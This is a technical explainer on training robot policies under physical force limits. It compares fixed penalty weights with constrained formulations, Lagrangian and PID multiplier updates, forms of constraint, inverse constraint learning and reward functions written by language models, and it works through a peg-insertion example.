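where J is the expected task return and J_C the expected number of steps above the limit. The constrained problem instead maximises J subject to J_C ≤ d, where the designer chooses d. The penalised version does not contain d at all. The designer has to find a weight that happens to bring the violations down to d, and for some tasks no such weight exists.

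### A limit that no weight can express

Suppose a robot can insert the peg in three ways, and the designer allows an average of at most one step above 20 N per attempt. The numbers are illustrative and undiscounted.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Steps above 20 N | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.9 | Total at w = 1.1 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
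| Middle | 6.8 | 1 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Middle is the best single behaviour that meets the limit, because fast breaks it and slow earns less. But no weight gives middle the highest total, since it beats slow only at weights below 0.8 and fast only at weights above 1.07. Fast has the highest total at every weight below 1, and slow at every weight above 1.

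A designer who tunes w by trial and error will see violations drop from four per attempt to none as w passes 1. A faster insertion can also meet the limit, but the designer could naturally conclude from this drop that only a slow one does.

Plotting reward against violations shows why no fixed weight selects middle. A straight line from slow to fast passes through a reward of 7 at one violation, and middle lies just below it at 6.8. Maximising a weighted sum never selects a behaviour that lies below a line between two others. If middle earned 7.5, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.83 and 1.5 would select it. Fixed weights can therefore work, but the designer can't tell in advance whether they will, because the policies must be trained before their rewards and violations can be plotted.

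### What random mixing changes

The robot can do better if it is allowed to choose its behaviour at random. Suppose it inserts the peg fast in 25% of attempts and slowly in the other 75%. Its average reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, and it spends an average of 0.25 × 4 = 1 step above 20 N. This mixture meets the limit and has a higher average reward than the middle behaviour.

When mixing is allowed, some weight gives the right value for the constrained problem. For any weight w, the highest value of reward − w × (violations − 1) across the behaviours is an upper bound on what a policy can earn within the limit of one violation. The bound is 8.5 at w = 0.5 and 8 at w = 2, and it is lowest at w = 1, where it is 7. The duality gap is the difference between this lowest bound and the best reward a policy can earn within the limit. Without mixing, the best reward is 6.8, so the gap is 0.2.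 Mixing raises the best reward to 7, which reduces the gap to zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero for any constrained Markov decision process in which rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The second requirement is known as Slater's condition, and the slow policy satisfies it in the peg example.

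In their proof, Paternain and colleagues describe each policy by the discounted share of time it spends in every combination of state and action. Return and cost are both weighted averages over these shares, so blending the shares of two policies blends their returns and costs in the same proportion. Some valid policy produces each blend, though it may have to choose actions at random. The best achievable reward, plotted against the limit, therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. From this they conclude that varying the weights gives the same set of best trade-offs as varying the limits.

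Even the right fixed weight does not guarantee the right policy. At w = 1, the fast policy, the slow policy and every mixture of them have a penalised total of 6. Training could therefore return the fast policy, with its four violations, instead of the mixture that is 25% fast, and still have solved the penalised problem perfectly.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this failure is complete. A robot moves between a base and two regions, and has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between its two options with a fair coin at every step solves the task, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

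A designer could replace the two requirements with weighted rewards for being in each region, with a step at the base worth 1. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to the base as often as it can and spends half its time there. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the best policy stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every place is worth the same, so every policy is optimal and the reward does not distinguish the right policy from the others.

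Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are probably common. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but a constrained problem often needs a random one. When only random policies solve the constrained problem, the right weight must produce a tie. They propose continually adjusting the weights while the robot operates, so that it alternates between policies and meets the requirements on average.

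The mixture may be undesirable for a physical limit because it meets the limit only on average, and one insertion in four would spend four steps above 20 N. A designer who wants every attempt to be acceptable may prefer middle, although its reward is lower.

Common robot policies may also be unable to represent the mixture. Paternain and colleagues extend their result to neural networks that can closely match any policy's action probabilities in every state. The error in the time shares is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the mismatch, or 100 times when γ is 0.99. But most robot policies output a single bell curve around one preferred command. This curve cannot represent a choice between two distinct approach speeds, so the extension does not strictly cover them.

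### Large penalties and the avoidance of contact

If the designer allows no violations, the slow behaviour is correct in the peg example, and any weight above 1 selects it. In general, the weight must exceed the largest extra reward per expected violation that any behaviour earns over the best behaviour with no violations. A large enough weight is therefore correct in principle.

How large the weight must be depends on the rare violations. Suppose a fourth behaviour earned 6.5 and went above 20 N on an average of 0.01 steps per attempt. It would earn 0.5 more than the slow behaviour with 0.01 more violations, so the weight would have to exceed 50 to rule it out. Slater's condition fails here because no policy can have fewer than zero violations, so the theorem on duality gaps does not apply.

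Noise may also give every way of inserting the peg a small risk of exceeding 20 N. In that case, the only policy with no violations is one that never touches the rim. A very large penalty weight makes that policy optimal under the designer's objective, even though it never inserts the peg.

The more common problem arises during training, before the robot has learned to insert the peg gently. Suppose one early contact in twenty leads to an insertion worth 6, and each contact brings an average of two steps above 20 N. With a penalty weight of w, the expected reward for making contact is then 0.3 − 2w. This is negative when w is above 0.15, so the policy does better by avoiding contact. But w has to exceed 1 for slow insertion to earn more reward than fast insertion once training is complete, so a weight that is right for the finished policy can stop the robot from ever learning the task.

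Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) observed this kind of failure in *Trajectory First*, a study of how to train several policies that solve one task in different ways. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to press a button set in a box. The reward at each step combines three terms:

r = 0.001 × closeness + 2.5 × button depth − 0.2 × tanh(F/20)

F is the largest force, in newtons, with which any part of the arm hits the box anywhere other than the button. Braun and colleagues sharply raised the collision penalty to simulate a badly specified reward. They then ran Domino, an existing algorithm that trains a set of policies to differ from one another while keeping each policy's return close to the best known. The resulting policies never touched the button, and their final returns were near zero.

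Their own method passed the same test. It first searches over complete arm motions with an evolutionary algorithm, then trains policies partly on the best motions found. Its return also fell with the raised penalty, but every policy still pressed the button, which shows that pressing it was still worth more than avoiding the box. Domino's policies did not discover this because they incurred the penalty during exploration before they reached the reward.

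Domino, an unusual algorithm, may have made matters worse. On this task, it requires each policy to earn at least half of the best return so far, which is a weak requirement while that return is near zero. However, one policy in the set trains on the task reward alone, and apparently it did not find the button either. A related failure occurred without the raised penalty when Braun and colleagues added random noise to the networks' parameters to encourage exploration. The arm often hit the box, and the final policies tended not to touch the button.

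Because of its shape, this penalty also discourages contact more than a limit would. At the default weight, the penalty per step is 0.05 for a 5 N touch on the box, 0.15 for a 20 N touch and 0.20 for a 60 N blow. The first 5 newtons add about as much as the increase from 20 to 60. Raising the weight penalizes light touches heavily but does little to separate a firm push from a dangerous one. A penalty on max(0, F − 20), the force above 20 N, would leave gentle contact unpenalized and keep growing as the force rises. It would still penalize the clumsy contacts of early training, so it would only reduce the problem.

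### The general case for constraints

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements across deep learning. None of their three arguments depends on robots.

The first argument is that the penalised and constrained problems can have different solutions. They illustrate it with a single number x between 0 and π/2:

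minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε

Since cos(x) falls and sin(x) rises as x grows, the best x is the largest one allowed, arcsin(ε). With ε = 0.5 this is π/6, or about 0.52, where the objective is 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x) for a fixed weight c. This function is concave over the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. The minimum is at π/2 when c is below 1, which breaks the constraint because sin(x) is 1 there, and at 0 when c is above 1, where the objective has its worst value, 1.

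Setting c to the theoretically correct weight, the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, does not help. For ε = 0.5 the multiplier is about 0.58, and the penalised function then has its maximum at π/6. The solution to the constrained problem is therefore the worst point on the interval for the penalised problem.

The cosine example is a smooth version of the three ways to insert a peg, and random mixing changes it in the same way. Choosing 0 half the time and π/2 the other half gives an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, which is better than 0.87. Random mixing is partly available in reinforcement learning, but not in most of deep learning, where x stands for the parameters of one network. The argument is therefore weaker for robot policies than for the classifiers that Ramirez and colleagues mainly have in mind, although the problem of ties at the right weight remains.

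Their second argument is that tuning a weight takes repeated training runs. A weight sets a rate of exchange between two quantities that usually have different units, and its effect on either is hard to predict. In one experiment, they wanted to remove at least half of a network's parameters, and they had to train it seven times, with a different weight each time, to get within one percentage point of that target.

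In another experiment, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Of those six, the one closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. A multiplier that adjusts itself during training reached the target with 84% accuracy, and did so for 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried. They acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might have found a suitable weight.

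This argument carries over to robots fairly well. A limit of 20 N, unlike a weight of 1.1, means the same thing on a different arm or with a different task reward. The savings may be smaller, however. Ramirez and colleagues measured an overhead of about 5% or less per training run for the adaptive method in supervised learning experiments, where a constraint adds only a few arithmetic operations. In reinforcement learning, each constraint usually needs its own critic. The adaptive method also needed a damping term to converge on the cosine problem, which is another setting to tune.

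The third argument is about accountability. If a team raises the permitted number of violations from one to four, the change is visible in the specification, and someone can object to it. In the peg example, lowering w from 1.1 to 0.9 increases the trained policy's violations from zero to four, but it looks like routine tuning. If the team then reports only insertion speed, people may not notice that the policy now exceeds the limit.

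A team can address much of this third problem without changing how it trains. It can state the 20 N limit explicitly, train with any penalty, and reject any policy that fails a separate force test. The team still has to repeat training runs, and there may be no penalty weight that produces the best acceptable policy.

### Where a fixed penalty is enough

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties suit preferences, such as smooth motion or low power use, better than limits do, because a sharp limit would create a boundary that the task doesn't have.

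Penalties also work with standard training software, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Ramirez and colleagues accept both points as reasons to use penalties for trade-offs, but not for requirements. They concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when it estimates violations from small samples. A network that meets a constraint on its training data may also break it on new data, but they reply that a penalised network has the same weakness. Similarly, a robot policy may stay below 20 N in simulation but exceed it on a real part with more friction.

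Some hard limits need no special treatment. If a policy trained on the task reward alone never comes near the 20 N force limit, the limit does not affect the solution. If the designer allows no violations and gentle insertion is easy to discover, a wide range of large penalty weights gives the right policy. In both cases the designer learns this by measuring the forces after training, so that test matters as much as the choice of weight.

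Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism, because they penalise only the amount by which a solution exceeds the limit. In the peg example, such a method would subtract w × max(0, J_C − 1). Fast would score 10 − 3w, while middle and slow would keep their full rewards of 6.8 and 6. Middle would therefore score highest of the three single behaviours for any weight above 1.07.

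Ordinary reward terms cannot express this penalty. A reward assigns a number to each step, and when the force passes 20 N, no one yet knows whether the average over all attempts will exceed one. The training algorithm has to estimate that average and adjust its updates accordingly, which makes it a constrained method.

### Choosing weights by trial and error

People usually find weights by training a policy, watching it and changing the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a 2026 benchmark discussed below, cites Booth and colleagues (2023) for the point that this is laborious and error-prone even for experts. Some of the clearest evidence that this practice is common comes from autonomous driving. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications in detail and asked their authors how they had designed their rewards. It received explanations for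 eight, and in all eight cases the authors had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the trained policy looked satisfactory.

Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. Without these details, a published penalty weight means little. If the force stays above 20 N for 0.2 seconds, a robot that makes 15 decisions a second incurs three penalties, while one that makes 50 decisions a second incurs ten. With the same weight per step, the second robot's total penalty is more than three times as large for the same contact.

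In a later experiment, the effect of a penalty weight varied widely between robots. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, trained five simulated robots to move while keeping their average torque below 0.4, with commands ranging from −1 to 1. They tried eight weights from 0.00001 to 100. Weights of 0.1 or less tended to give higher rewards and more violation, and weights of 1 or more tended to give lower rewards and less violation, but no single weight suited all five robots.

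Fixed weights only partly explain the violations. The underlying method keeps a population of policies that it selects by reward alone, and these policies supply much of the training data. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, violations fell early in training and then rose again, even with large weights. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between selecting policies by reward alone and enforcing the constraint. Two of the five robots also exceeded the torque limit under every constrained method compared, including those with adaptive weights.

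A designer can catch some bad weights before training. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories. For the peg, a person who takes the limit seriously would rank middle first, slow second and fast last. Ranking middle above slow requires a weight below 0.8, while ranking slow above fast requires one above 1. The designer could discover from a few recorded insertions that no weight reproduces this ranking. The check depends on the person knowing the forces involved, and according to the paper, the metric can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person wants.

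### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares the resulting methods on a common set of simulated tasks. Eureka, an influential early method, prompts a language model with a description of the task and information about the simulator, and the model writes reward functions in Python.

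In one round on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight reward functions, and Eureka trained a separate policy with each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model data on how each of the reward's terms had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version. According to the benchmark, rewards produced this way typically far outperform human-written ones.

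Whether reward functions written by a language model keep a robot within a limit depends on how the method chooses between them. Eureka ranks them by a task score that comes with the benchmark. If that score ignores force, Eureka favours a reward function that trains the robot to insert the peg faster, however hard the robot presses. The language model might add a force penalty unprompted, but Eureka would then favour a smaller penalty whenever it gave a higher score.

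Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns in the benchmark, probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. People do the same search over weights by hand, and neither they nor a language model can reach the middle option in the peg example this way. A language model could instead change the structure of the reward, for example by rewarding a particular approach speed near the rim. Some newer methods try to encourage larger changes of this kind.

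Other methods don't use the benchmark's score. One, called RDA, shows images from each attempt to a vision-language model, which rates how well the robot completed the task. Images can show whether a peg is in the hole, but they reveal little about contact force. Human ratings give an idea of how difficult this makes judging by sight. Two of the benchmark's authors rated videos of trained policies, and their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on tabletop manipulation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.36 on Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks in which force on the patient matters.

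One Assistax task asks a robot to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A policy trained on a machine-written reward earned at least 75% of the maximum score on the task's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 N, roughly the weight of 300 kg and 150 times the limit in the peg example. Such a force could cause severe pain, according to the benchmark.

The policy scored poorly on Assistax's second reward, which represents the patient's preferences, so the simulator already provided the information needed to reject the policy. This case shows that a policy can earn a high task score while applying a force far beyond any reasonable limit, though a single case does not show how often machine-written rewards lead to dangerous forces.

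These methods could apply a force limit when selecting a policy. The program would count how many steps per attempt each trained policy spends above 20 N, discard the policies that average more than the permitted number, and rank the rest by task score. The limit would stay the same whatever weights the language model wrote. In the peg example, with at most one step above 20 N allowed, the program would discard the fast policy. It would select the middle policy if one of the candidate rewards had produced it, and the slow policy otherwise.

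## Turning a physical limit into a constraint that training can measure

Counting the steps above 20 N is only one way to check a force limit. A 20 N limit could apply to the average force across steps, to 99% of steps, to 99% of attempts, or to every step of every attempt. Some of these versions, like a weighted sum, let low-force steps offset a high-force one.

An insertion might last 500 control steps, or ten seconds at 50 steps a second, with a force of 2 N on 499 steps and 200 N on the remaining step. The average force is (499 × 2 + 200)/500, or about 2.4 N, so the attempt meets a 5 N limit on average force even though the peg breaks. The force on that one step could reach 1,502 N before the average exceeded 5 N.

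Limiting the share of steps above 20 N prevents gentle steps from offsetting a violent one. But a limit of 1% still allows five of the 500 steps to exceed 20 N, and five steps last a tenth of a second, long enough for a whole impact. A policy could hit the rim once in every attempt, break every peg and still meet the limit.

### The main forms of constraint

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of constraint. The table uses a slightly different selection. F_t is the contact force at step t, f_t is any measured quantity, c_t is a cost and P is a probability.

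| Constraint | Formula | A quantity it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[f_t] ≤ D | Sliding speed of a walking robot's feet |
| Step probability | P(F_t > 20 N) ≤ D | Brief overloads that do no lasting harm |
| Discounted total | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d | Wear in a task with no fixed end |
| Episode probability | P(F_t > 20 N at any step) ≤ δ | Broken pegs, or falls of a humanoid |
| Per-step | F_t ≤ 20 N at every t | Peak force on a brittle part |
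| Worst-case | Largest F_t ≤ 20 N over all steps and all conditions in a stated range | Force on a person |

A limit on the average works for quantities whose ordinary variation is harmless. Kim and colleagues limit the average speed at which their four-legged robots' feet slide to 0.2 metres per second, because a foot on slippery ground will sometimes slide whatever the policy does.

The episode probability is much stricter than the step probability, since one bad step in 500 makes the whole episode count as a failure. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to walk with its base at least 0.67 m above the ground and its tilt within set bounds, and reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. That share can't be compared directly with a violation rate, which is a share of steps.

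A worst-case constraint also covers conditions that training may not have sampled. If the simulator draws friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.5, a policy that never exceeds 20 N in training may still exceed that limit on a part with a coefficient of 0.7.

### What an average over episodes permits

A limit on an average allows some attempts to exceed it if others stay far enough below it, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out that this can happen even under an optimal policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the problem with a small task in which an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, after which it adds no more of either.

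If every episode must stay within five units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay within five, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Both policies earn an average reward of five units, but the random one does more than five units of damage in a third of episodes and at least 15 units in about 6% of them. To stop after exactly five, the policy needs a running count of the damage, which a robot policy has only if the designer adds it to the observation.

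A promise of safety "with high probability" can also refer to the training process rather than the robot's attempts. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy selected for execution meets a limit on expected total cost. Because the limit applies to an expected value, a policy that meets it can still sometimes break a peg.

### Discounted totals and late violations

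Many constrained training algorithms need a discounted total, so Kim and colleagues convert their other limits into one. If the expected cost is D at every step, its discounted total is D(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals D/(1 − γ). They therefore set

d = D/(1 − γ)

With D = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, for example, d is 1. Their own D for most limits on undesirable events is 0.025.

They avoid D = 0 because chance makes it hard to satisfy, and because their training method needs some room below the limit.

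The conversion assumes that violations are spread evenly over time. With γ = 0.99, a violation on the first step has a weight of 1, while one 400 steps later has a weight of 0.018. In a 500-step insertion, a policy could exceed 20 N on each of the last 92 steps, or 18% of the total, and still meet a nominal 1% limit because its discounted total would be just under 1. This is a problem for insertion, where most of the contact comes late.

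*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), a study of walking robots, expresses the discounted constraint as the probability of a violation at a randomly drawn step, with earlier steps more likely to be drawn. In the 500-step example, the drawn step has a 64% chance of being among the first 100 and a 1.1% chance of being among the last 100.

This problem may be smaller in actual code. To compare a policy with its limit, Kim and colleagues estimate the discounted total as the average cost divided by 1 − γ. If that average weights all recorded steps equally, as the formula suggests, late violations count as much as early ones. A designer who reuses the conversion should check whether the program computes the discounted total itself or this estimate.

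### From violating steps to broken parts

For a peg that breaks, the relevant number is the share of attempts with any violation. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that connects it to the number of violating steps:

P(at least one violation) ≤ E[number of violating steps]

To keep breakage to 1% of attempts, a designer can therefore allow an average of 0.01 violating steps per attempt. In a 500-step attempt, this is a violation rate of 0.002%, 500 times stricter than the 1% limit above. This allowance can be stricter than necessary. If every impact lasts five steps, it permits an impact in only 0.2% of attempts.

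Mestres and colleagues build this allowance into the cost. For a tolerated failure probability δ, each safe step has a cost of −δ/500 and each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/500, and the expected total must not exceed zero. With δ = 1% and no discounting, a safe attempt has a total cost of −0.01 and an attempt with one unsafe step has a total cost of 0.99, so it takes 99 safe attempts to offset the unsafe one.

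They found that constraining the share of failed attempts directly tended to stall learning, and suggest that the signal may be too sparse because it only records whether the whole episode was safe. They therefore train on a smoothed per-step cost, which they discount because that worked better in practice.

Discounting weakens the guarantee, and Mestres and colleagues derive a bound on how much. For 500 steps and γ = 0.99 (an illustrative value), a nominal 1% limit guarantees only that at most about 30% of attempts contain a violation. With the unsmoothed cost, a policy could reach 30% by committing all its violations on the last step. If they all came on the first step, at most 0.2% of attempts could contain one.

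Dividing the allowance by 30 restores the 1% guarantee but allows a first-step violation in at most one attempt in 15,000. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) similarly tightens its constraints by margins chosen to keep the promised probability up to a set time horizon.

Whatever the training constraint, a designer can test the trained policy to estimate how often it fails. About 300 attempts without a violation are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of attempts fail under the test conditions. Brown and colleagues broke no pegs in 500 simulated trials, which puts their policies' failure rate in those simulations below about 0.6% at the same confidence level.

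### Limits on every step

State-wise safe reinforcement learning limits the cost at every step instead of the total cost. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the problem as a constrained Markov decision process in which each transition between states must satisfy a hard cost limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the constraint as h(x_t) ≤ 0 for all t, where x_t is the state at time t. For the peg, h would be the contact force minus 20 N.

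Applying the limit separately at every step gives a 500-step insertion 500 constraints. According to *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), the computation then grows almost with the cube of the episode's length. Constraining the largest cost in the episode is easier, and if that cost is within the limit, the cost at every step is too.

Standard algorithms handle sums, but a maximum can be written as a sum. The program keeps the highest force so far as part of the state and, at each step, counts only the increase in that value. If the forces are 2, 15, 8 and 200 N, the increases are 2, 13, 0 and 185 N, which add up to 200 N. Without discounting, the total always equals the peak force.

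The outcome still depends on whether the algorithm limits the average maximum or the chance of exceeding the limit. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) limits the expected maximum. If nine attempts in ten peak at 10 N and the tenth at 100 N, the expected peak is 19 N, so a policy that breaks a tenth of the pegs meets a 20 N limit. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* aims to keep the maximum within its limit with high probability. Both methods are called "state-wise", so a designer needs to check what probability a method attaches to its limit.

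### When the constraint itself is wrong

Training can enforce a physical limit only on the values it measures. In the humanoid experiments by Mestres and colleagues, the simulator computes physics 200 times a second and the policy acts 50 times a second. At those rates, reading contact force only once per policy step would miss three in four peaks that last a single physics step. Recording the highest force since the last policy step solves this in simulation. On a real robot, the sensor's sampling and filtering may still hide the peak.

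The peak force in a real collision depends on how much the parts deform, but in simulation it can depend on the simulator's settings. Suppose a gripper and peg with a combined mass of 0.5 kg hit the rim at 0.2 metres per second and stop, which is an impulse of 0.1 newton-seconds. A simulator that stops them within one time step and reports the average force over that step gives 20 N with a 5 ms step and 100 N with a 1 ms step.

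Impulse is less sensitive to the time step than force, so it is a useful second quantity to limit. Zhang and colleagues describe limits on the magnitude, rate of change and impulse of a force, with different values for different phases or surfaces. A designer could limit impulse at first contact and force during sustained pressing. If tests on the real robot show forces 30% above the simulated ones, the training limit needs to be about 15 N to keep real forces within 20 N.

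Such tests cover only what the robot can measure. Kim and colleagues recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor walking and confirmed that joint angles, speeds and torques met their constraints. They did not check the other constraints, such as the one on foot sliding, this way because the robot's sensors don't observe those quantities directly.

A limit may also protect the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues take the joint speed and torque ranges from the robot's description file, which lists what the motors can withstand. A joint rated for 80 newton-metres can push with 100 N at the end of a 0.8 m arm, so a policy could stay within every motor limit and still press on the peg with five times the permitted force. The hardware range was not always suitable even for joint angles. Kim and colleagues set the hip range of a simulated Atlas humanoid by hand, after watching videos of the robot walking,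 to keep it from spreading its legs too far.

Combining several limits into one constraint can loosen them. Kim and colleagues give each joint that leaves its range a cost of one divided by the number of joints. With 12 joints and a threshold of 0.025, a single joint could be out of range on 30% of steps and still meet the constraint. They measured an angle cost of 0.007 outdoors, which could mean that some joint was out of range up to 8% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid this by keeping more than 60 limits separate.

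Zhang and colleagues point to standards such as ISO/TS 15066, which inform how much force is permissible in contact with people. They also discuss systems that turn spoken or written rules, such as a 5 N limit on a cable, into numerical constraints. Current models misinterpret force limits, so an engineer should check the resulting number before using it in training.

Some sets of limits have no solution. If the tightest pegs need 24 N to go in, no policy can insert every peg and keep every step below 20 N. Kim and colleagues expect their method to satisfy all constraints only if some policy can. During training, the method temporarily loosens any limit that the policy is far from meeting, which lets learning continue. If the set of limits is impossible, the program may therefore keep running while the costs level off above their limits.

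To look for such a conflict, a designer can drop speed and smoothness from the reward and train only for low force, while requiring successful insertion so that the policy cannot keep force low by avoiding contact. A failed run suggests a conflict but doesn't prove one, since the algorithm may have missed a policy that exists. Mestres and colleagues made a strict limit easier to reach by tightening it gradually. Their crawling humanoid had to keep its base and head below 0.3 m at first and below 0.2 m later.

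### Learning a limit from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody knows the limit. An experienced worker may fit delicate connectors for years without damaging one, yet be unable to state the force limit in newtons. Inverse constraint learning tries to recover the constraint from recordings of such work.

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) assume that the reward is known and alternate between two steps. They train a policy to maximise the reward under the current constraint. Then they change the cost function to raise the cost of the policies trained so far, while keeping the average cost of the demonstrations within a fixed limit.

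With a reward for speed, the first policy might slam the connector in. The demonstrations never show this, so the second step can give slamming a high cost, and the next policy has to be gentler. Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this process arrives at the expert's behaviour, provided that no other policy earns the same return. Their practical version simplifies the second step, so the proof no longer applies, although it converged in their experiments.

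The learned constraint limits an average over attempts. Gaurav and colleagues chose this form because it tolerates sensor noise and occasional violations by the expert. That tolerance is a drawback for a connector that breaks on a single hard push, because the constraint may occasionally permit one.

A demonstration also does not reveal why the expert acted that way. Suppose the worker never presses harder than 12 N. The connector may break at 13 N, or the worker may prefer a quiet insertion. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can reflect a reward, a constraint or both, so they assume the reward is known. If that reward includes only speed, their method will treat a preference for quiet as a limit. If the fastest insertion never needs more than 12 N, the first policy already matches the demonstrations and the method learns nothing about the breaking force.

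The learned cost also has no natural unit. Doubling both the cost function and its permitted level leaves the constraint unchanged, so Gaurav and colleagues fix the level in advance and learn only the function. An engineer who wants a limit in newtons would have to evaluate the function over a range of forces and see where it rises. Gaurav and colleagues cite Bayesian methods that keep several candidate constraints, each with a probability, because the demonstrations are not enough to identify the true one. An engineer with spare connectors could find the limit more directly by pressing a few until they break.

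## Training with penalties that adjust and with barriers

After a designer chooses a cost and a limit on it, training must still find a good policy that meets the limit, and a fixed penalty weight may never produce one. Constrained algorithms adjust the weight during training, restrict how far each update can move the policy, or make the penalty grow as the policy's cost nears the limit. Most use an estimate of average cost, so they enforce at most a limit on that average.

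### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method replaces the fixed weight w with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which training raises while the policy breaks the limit and lowers while there is slack. The problem becomes

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) ]

For any fixed λ, the inner part is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. The outer part sets the weight. If the policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive and a larger λ lowers the total, so the minimisation raises λ. If there is slack, it lowers λ, though never below zero. Training alternates between the two parts:

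1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost J_C.
2. Change the multiplier to max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d)), where K_I is a step size.
3. Update the policy to increase J − λJ_C, usually with one critic for reward and another for cost.

In the peg example, mixing slow and fast insertions gives a reward of 6 + C, where C is the average number of steps above 20 N and lies between 0 and 4. The limit on C is 1, so the best mixture has C = 1 and a reward of 7, and the correct multiplier λ is 1. Suppose K_I is 0.5 and each policy update follows the slope of the penalised reward, so that the update changes C by 1 − λ. Training starts from the fast insertion with λ = 0.

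| Round | Measured steps above 20 N | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 1.72 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| 13 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| 14 | 1.19 | 1.71 |

In the first round, the multiplier λ rises by 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5, and C then falls by 0.5. Because λ keeps accumulating violations while the policy is still responding, it reaches 3.13, three times its correct value. The policy then inserts slowly for five rounds, earning 6 instead of 7, until λ has fallen. By then λ is too low, and violations rise back to twice the limit.

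A designer who stopped training in round 12 would get a policy that exceeds 20 N in two steps per attempt, even though λ is close to its correct value. Saving policies throughout training and choosing one that passes a separate force test is therefore safer.

### Damping the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the usual multiplier update as integral control, which responds to the accumulated error. Engineers know that a badly tuned integral controller oscillates, and they commonly add a proportional and a derivative term, which together make a PID controller. Applied to the multiplier, this gives

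λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current violation J_C − d, and I is the running sum of violations, kept at or above zero. The term ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell.

With K_P = 1 and K_D = 0, the first round of the peg example gives λ = 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and C drops from 4 to 0.5. C then rises to 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94, approaching the limit from below without crossing it. The proportional term becomes zero when the violation ends, and the integral term supplies the long-run weight of 1.

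The derivative term reacts before a violation. In round 9 of the table above, C rises from 0 to 0.38, which is still within the limit. With K_D = 1, that rise would increase λ from 0.31 to 0.69 one round before C exceeds the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. The plain Lagrangian method oscillated or overshot in most of these tasks. On a four-legged robot with 12 joints, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and the derivative term prevented the remaining overshoot. Raising K_I alone also suppressed the oscillation, but it made λ swing between extremes and reduced the return.

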